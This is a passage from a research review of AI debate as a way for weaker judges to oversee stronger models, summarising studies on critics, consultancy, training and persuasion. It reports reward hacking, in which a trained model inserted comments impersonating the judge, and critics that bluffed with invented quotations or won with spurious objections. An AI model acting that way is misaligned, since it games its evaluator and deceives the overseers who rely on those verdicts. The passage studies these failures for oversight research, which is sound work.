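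But somebody has to decide that the attack deserves 0.5 and not 0.9, because a party who dislikes the verdict could otherwise keep adjusting the numbers until the verdict changed. DF-QuAD also cannot determine whether newspapers really reported faulty airbags, or whether such reports are a good reason to think a car unsafe. In these systems, a language model judges both when it assigns the strengths and links, so its judgment still shapes the verdict.

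Style can influence those inputs too, because the model rates the arguments from their wording, even though the formula takes no account of eloquence. Alfano and colleagues raise an argument's starting strength if the model assigns its words a high probability given the preceding text, which could favour a conventional argument over an original one.

A debater trained to win could also learn to exploit the formula. In the car example, repeating the airbag argument in different words reversed the verdict. A judge who noticed the repetition would ignore it, but the formula counts both versions unless someone merges them first. Computed verdicts therefore seem more useful as a check on a judge than as a replacement. If the computed verdict differs from the judge's, people can use the graph to help find the link or premise responsible.

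None of these experiments tests a weaker overseer against stronger debaters. Han and colleagues used records of human debates, and Freedman and colleagues had one model both write and rate the arguments. In Misra and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored arguments from writers that included the stronger Claude Opus 4.5, but the writers had no false answer to defend and no reward for winning. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) does test a weaker judge, but lets it decide the verdict.

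## Does debate lead a weaker judge to the right verdict?

A debate is worth running only if the judge reaches the right verdict more often with it than without it. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues to the judge unopposed. In early studies, researchers assigned the consultant an answer to defend, and half the time that answer was wrong. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says that the AI judge in one such study believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge who did this whether or not the consultant was right would be correct 50% of the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), no better than guessing between two answers. Debate has more difficulty beating a judge who works alone, or "open consultancy", in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

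### From hidden texts to harder problems

In the first experiments, in 2022, one or two rounds of debate between people did not significantly help other people answer hard reading questions, according to Kenton and colleagues. Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, held longer debates about stories that the judges could not read. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

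*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% to 76% and of human judges from 60% to 88%. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) then trained a model to win such debates, which made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate.

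In these studies, judges were at a disadvantage mainly because they had not seen the relevant text. If the judge of Paul and Olga's dispute has not seen the garage's report on the car, Olga can quote a line about a worn brake, and the judge will understand it at once. If the judge has the whole report but knows nothing about brakes, quoting the line adds nothing, and Olga has to explain it through claims the judge can check. People who supervise AI systems more capable than themselves will often be in this second position.

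Debate helps less when the judge can also read the text, which suggests that the debaters helped partly by finding evidence. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, a 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton, extended the tests to mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. In those tests, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

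### When does a critic help?

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal investigated when debate helps a judge who can see everything. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution. A second copy, the critic, decided whether to agree and gave reasons. Both then made two further speeches, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, which used the same solution but no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from examples and applying it to a coloured grid.

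Elasky and colleagues measured the judge by macro-F1. For the correct solutions, let P be the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and R the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Macro-F1 is the average of this F1 and a second one, calculated in the same way for the incorrect solutions the judge rejects. Suppose 60.8% of the solutions are correct and the judge accepts everything. Its accuracy is 60.8%, but its F1 is 0.756 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.378. A judge who simply agrees with the proposer, as judges in consultancy tend to do, therefore gets a low score.

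| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
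| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two results are too small to distinguish from chance. In the other three pairs, debate reduced the share of all verdicts that wrongly accepted a solution by 7 to 10 percentage points, but hardly changed the share that wrongly rejected one. This reduction matters if developers use the verdicts as rewards, because accepting a wrong solution reinforces the model's faulty reasoning.

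In all five pairs, the debater's model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone cannot explain why only some pairs gained. The gains tracked whether the critic classified solutions better than the judge did from the solution alone. In the pairs that gained, the critic was better, and the judge's score after seeing the critic's reasons came within three points of the critic's own. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was better by only 0.7 points. With five pairs, this explanation is a hypothesis that fits the data, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

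They also reran the larger Qwen pair's programming debates with a stronger judge and with a simpler prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and trace the code for itself.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original prompt | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler prompt | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original prompt | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
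| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler prompt | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

The debate scores barely change, and the gain shrinks because the judge's score without a critic rises. About half of the original 14-point gain came from a prompt that made the smaller judge too suspicious. In one debate, it rejected a correct program that both debaters had endorsed, citing a bug that the line above prevented. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pair.

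### Does the judge check the objection?

A good objection helps only if the judge uses it. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read a sample of the judges' correct verdicts and note whether the judge had done any checking of its own. In the three pairs that gained, judges checked in 88% to 100% of these verdicts under consultancy and 91% to 100% under debate. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% under consultancy but only 31% under debate, and the smallest Qwen judge fell from 67% to 53%. Under debate, these two judges more often took the critic's objection as evidence and summarised it without doing their own checking.

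One of the successes concerned a problem about trees, in which nodes branch from a single root. Given n nodes and a total s, the program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to s, where a node's subtree is the node and everything below it. The program rejected totals below n as impossible, but the true minimum is 2n − 1. Attaching all the other nodes directly to the root achieves this minimum, with n for the root and 1 for each of the others. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, then accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3. The smallest possible total for three nodes is 5, so the program should have refused, and the judge rejected the program.

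In the gpt-oss pair, a program had to print the number of points to block on a grid. For n = 0 the right answer is 1, but the program printed 4. The critic raised this case in its last speech but misreported the output as 0. The judge replied with a table that wrongly showed the program having a special rule for n = 0 and printing 1. It accepted the program with a stated confidence of 99%.

Other evidence weakens the contrast between the two groups. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a blog post that Elasky and colleagues rewrote in June, reports what happened when the critic was wrong. For the larger Qwen pair, which had gained from debate, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because critics make more mistakes on hard problems. But the post concludes that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping"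 much of the time, despite instructions to verify. A judge can trace a program and still reach the critic's conclusion, even when it is wrong. The figures for checking also come from a single model's reading, which nobody compared with human ratings.

The new version adds mathematics, where debate beat consultancy for two of three pairs, including gpt-oss. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the proposer's solution, 0.746 after a debate, and 0.682 after a consultancy. In that case, debate avoided the harm done by one-sided advocacy but did not improve on showing the judge the solution alone.

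A commenter objected that debate might score higher on macro-F1 only because consultancy makes judges say yes more often. Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting plain accuracy, which debate raised by about 11 percentage points for both puzzle pairs and by 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair on programming. The choice of measure therefore does not explain the result. The commenter also said that a critic who is free to agree is more like the judge's assistant than an adversary. This objection is fair and limits what the experiment tests, because a critic with no reason to mislead is easier to trust than a debater assigned to defend a falsehood.

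### Do replies after the first objection matter?

Elasky and colleagues also showed the judge only the proposer's solution and the critic's opening message. In the three pairs that gained, the judge gave the same verdict as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. In the smallest Qwen pair, with the later speeches, 104 rejections became acceptances and 28 acceptances became rejections, but the judge became no more accurate overall.

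Argument-game rules about relevance, retraction and concession all govern what happens after the first objection. In Prakken's ten-move dispute, the lead changes with every move, so these rules can affect the outcome. But if the verdict in an AI debate is already settled by the first objection, adding them would do little to improve the debate.

But the experiment gave later turns little chance to matter. The debaters could not change sides during a debate, so a critic whose objection failed could not concede the point and withdraw its verdict. They also spoke simultaneously, so neither could answer what the other said in the same round. The judge was free to ignore an unanswered objection, as it did in the n = 0 case, whereas under Prakken's status rule the objection would have put the critic ahead. One failing input is also enough to refute a program, which leaves less to argue about than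 a legal claim or a research plan would.

Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusion to verdicts on finished answers. In the first version of their post, they say later speeches might still be useful in training, for example by producing more varied debates to learn from.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a cheaper substitute for training in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, about 52,500 texts in all. A weaker judge gave each exchange a score J, its estimate of the chance that the solution was correct. With a solution a and a critique c, the ideal proposer picks

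max over a of (min over c of J(a, c)),

which is the solution that does best against its most damaging critique. The researchers approximated this by having each side choose the best of a limited number of samples.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made the proposer win more often but give correct solutions less often. Adding a critic reversed this. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and on an older set of grid puzzles, but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no detectable difference. The main experiment covered only 28 questions. The debaters also had to write without reasoning first, so critics often listed several false flaws before finding a real one.

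### What happens when debaters train against the judge?

Kenton and colleagues used a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to train Gemini 2.5 Flash. One copy of the model, Alice, solved competition-style mathematics problems, and in the debate version another copy, Bob, criticised her solutions. The judge voted eight times. Alice's reward r was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was 1 − r. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

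Without Bob, Alice soon learned to exploit the judge. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through, nearly all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the true answers. Her accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is the more useful result. When nobody knows the true answers, developers can't tell when to stop training, so it is dangerous to rely on a method that gets worse after its peak.

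Letting Alice answer Bob brought no benefit with the normal judge, but it helped when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Bob then began to bluff, inventing quotations and claiming that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could reply, the judge returned to the mathematical details, and Alice's accuracy nearly matched what she had achieved with one critique and the normal judge. Her replies had faults too, since she used capitals and accused Bob. Still, this is the best evidence so far that a right of reply can help, and debate is intended for weak judges like this one.

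When prompted to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws, Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end. He learned the same nitpicking style as under a prompt to attack. Conceding lowers Bob's reward even when Alice is right, so he is unlikely to keep following an instruction to concede unless the rewards support it. In the comments on their post, Elasky and colleagues describe rewards that might do so. A critic who agrees with a correct solution gets nothing, one who disputes it loses, and both debaters lose if they agree on a wrong one. They have not yet trained a model this way.

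In another test, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to reward Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether or not it favoured Alice. He improved only slowly. When they instead rewarded him for classifying the solutions himself, he learned to do so accurately. Recognising a correct solution was easier for him than convincing the judge that it was correct. They also report that in a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and others, solutions improved while the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

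*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao et al., 2025) uses one model to criticise a mathematical proof and another to check whether the reported faults are real. Without this check, the first model could earn full marks by giving a bad proof the right low grade for invented reasons. This resembles a game in which objections can themselves be challenged, except that the second model is an examiner with no side to defend.

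### People as judges, and the risk of persuasion

Carro and colleagues tested 507 human judges on scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. Each judge chose between two statements. One pair, for example, was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market in supersonic aircraft or only explored the idea. The judges then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three short turns each, and chose again.

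Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but did not change significantly after a consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). The debate group had more room to improve because it started below the 50% expected from guessing, and it finished only modestly above 50%. When the second question concerned a related subject instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. This increase was not statistically significant, though Carro and colleagues describe it as the benefit transferring.

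Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both already answered most questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than the people did.

Using several judges helped human judges more than model judges. When people voted, with more confident votes counting for more, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. No method of combining model judges' verdicts produced a significant gain. In panels of similar judges who discussed their answers, minorities abandoned initially right answers more often than they corrected initially wrong ones. The pattern reversed in panels of dissimilar judges.

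A judge may side with the more persuasive debater rather than the one who is right. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Debate tries to counter this risk by giving each side an equally persuasive advocate. If skill helps both sides equally, its effects cancel out, and any advantage that comes from being right remains. Khan and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. But those debaters could quote a text that settled the question, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine.

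Skill cancels out less fully when one debater always attacks. Kenton and colleagues' critic earns its reward by getting solutions rejected, including correct ones, so any trick that works on the judge increases its reward every time. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless rules such as the study's word limits restrain them.
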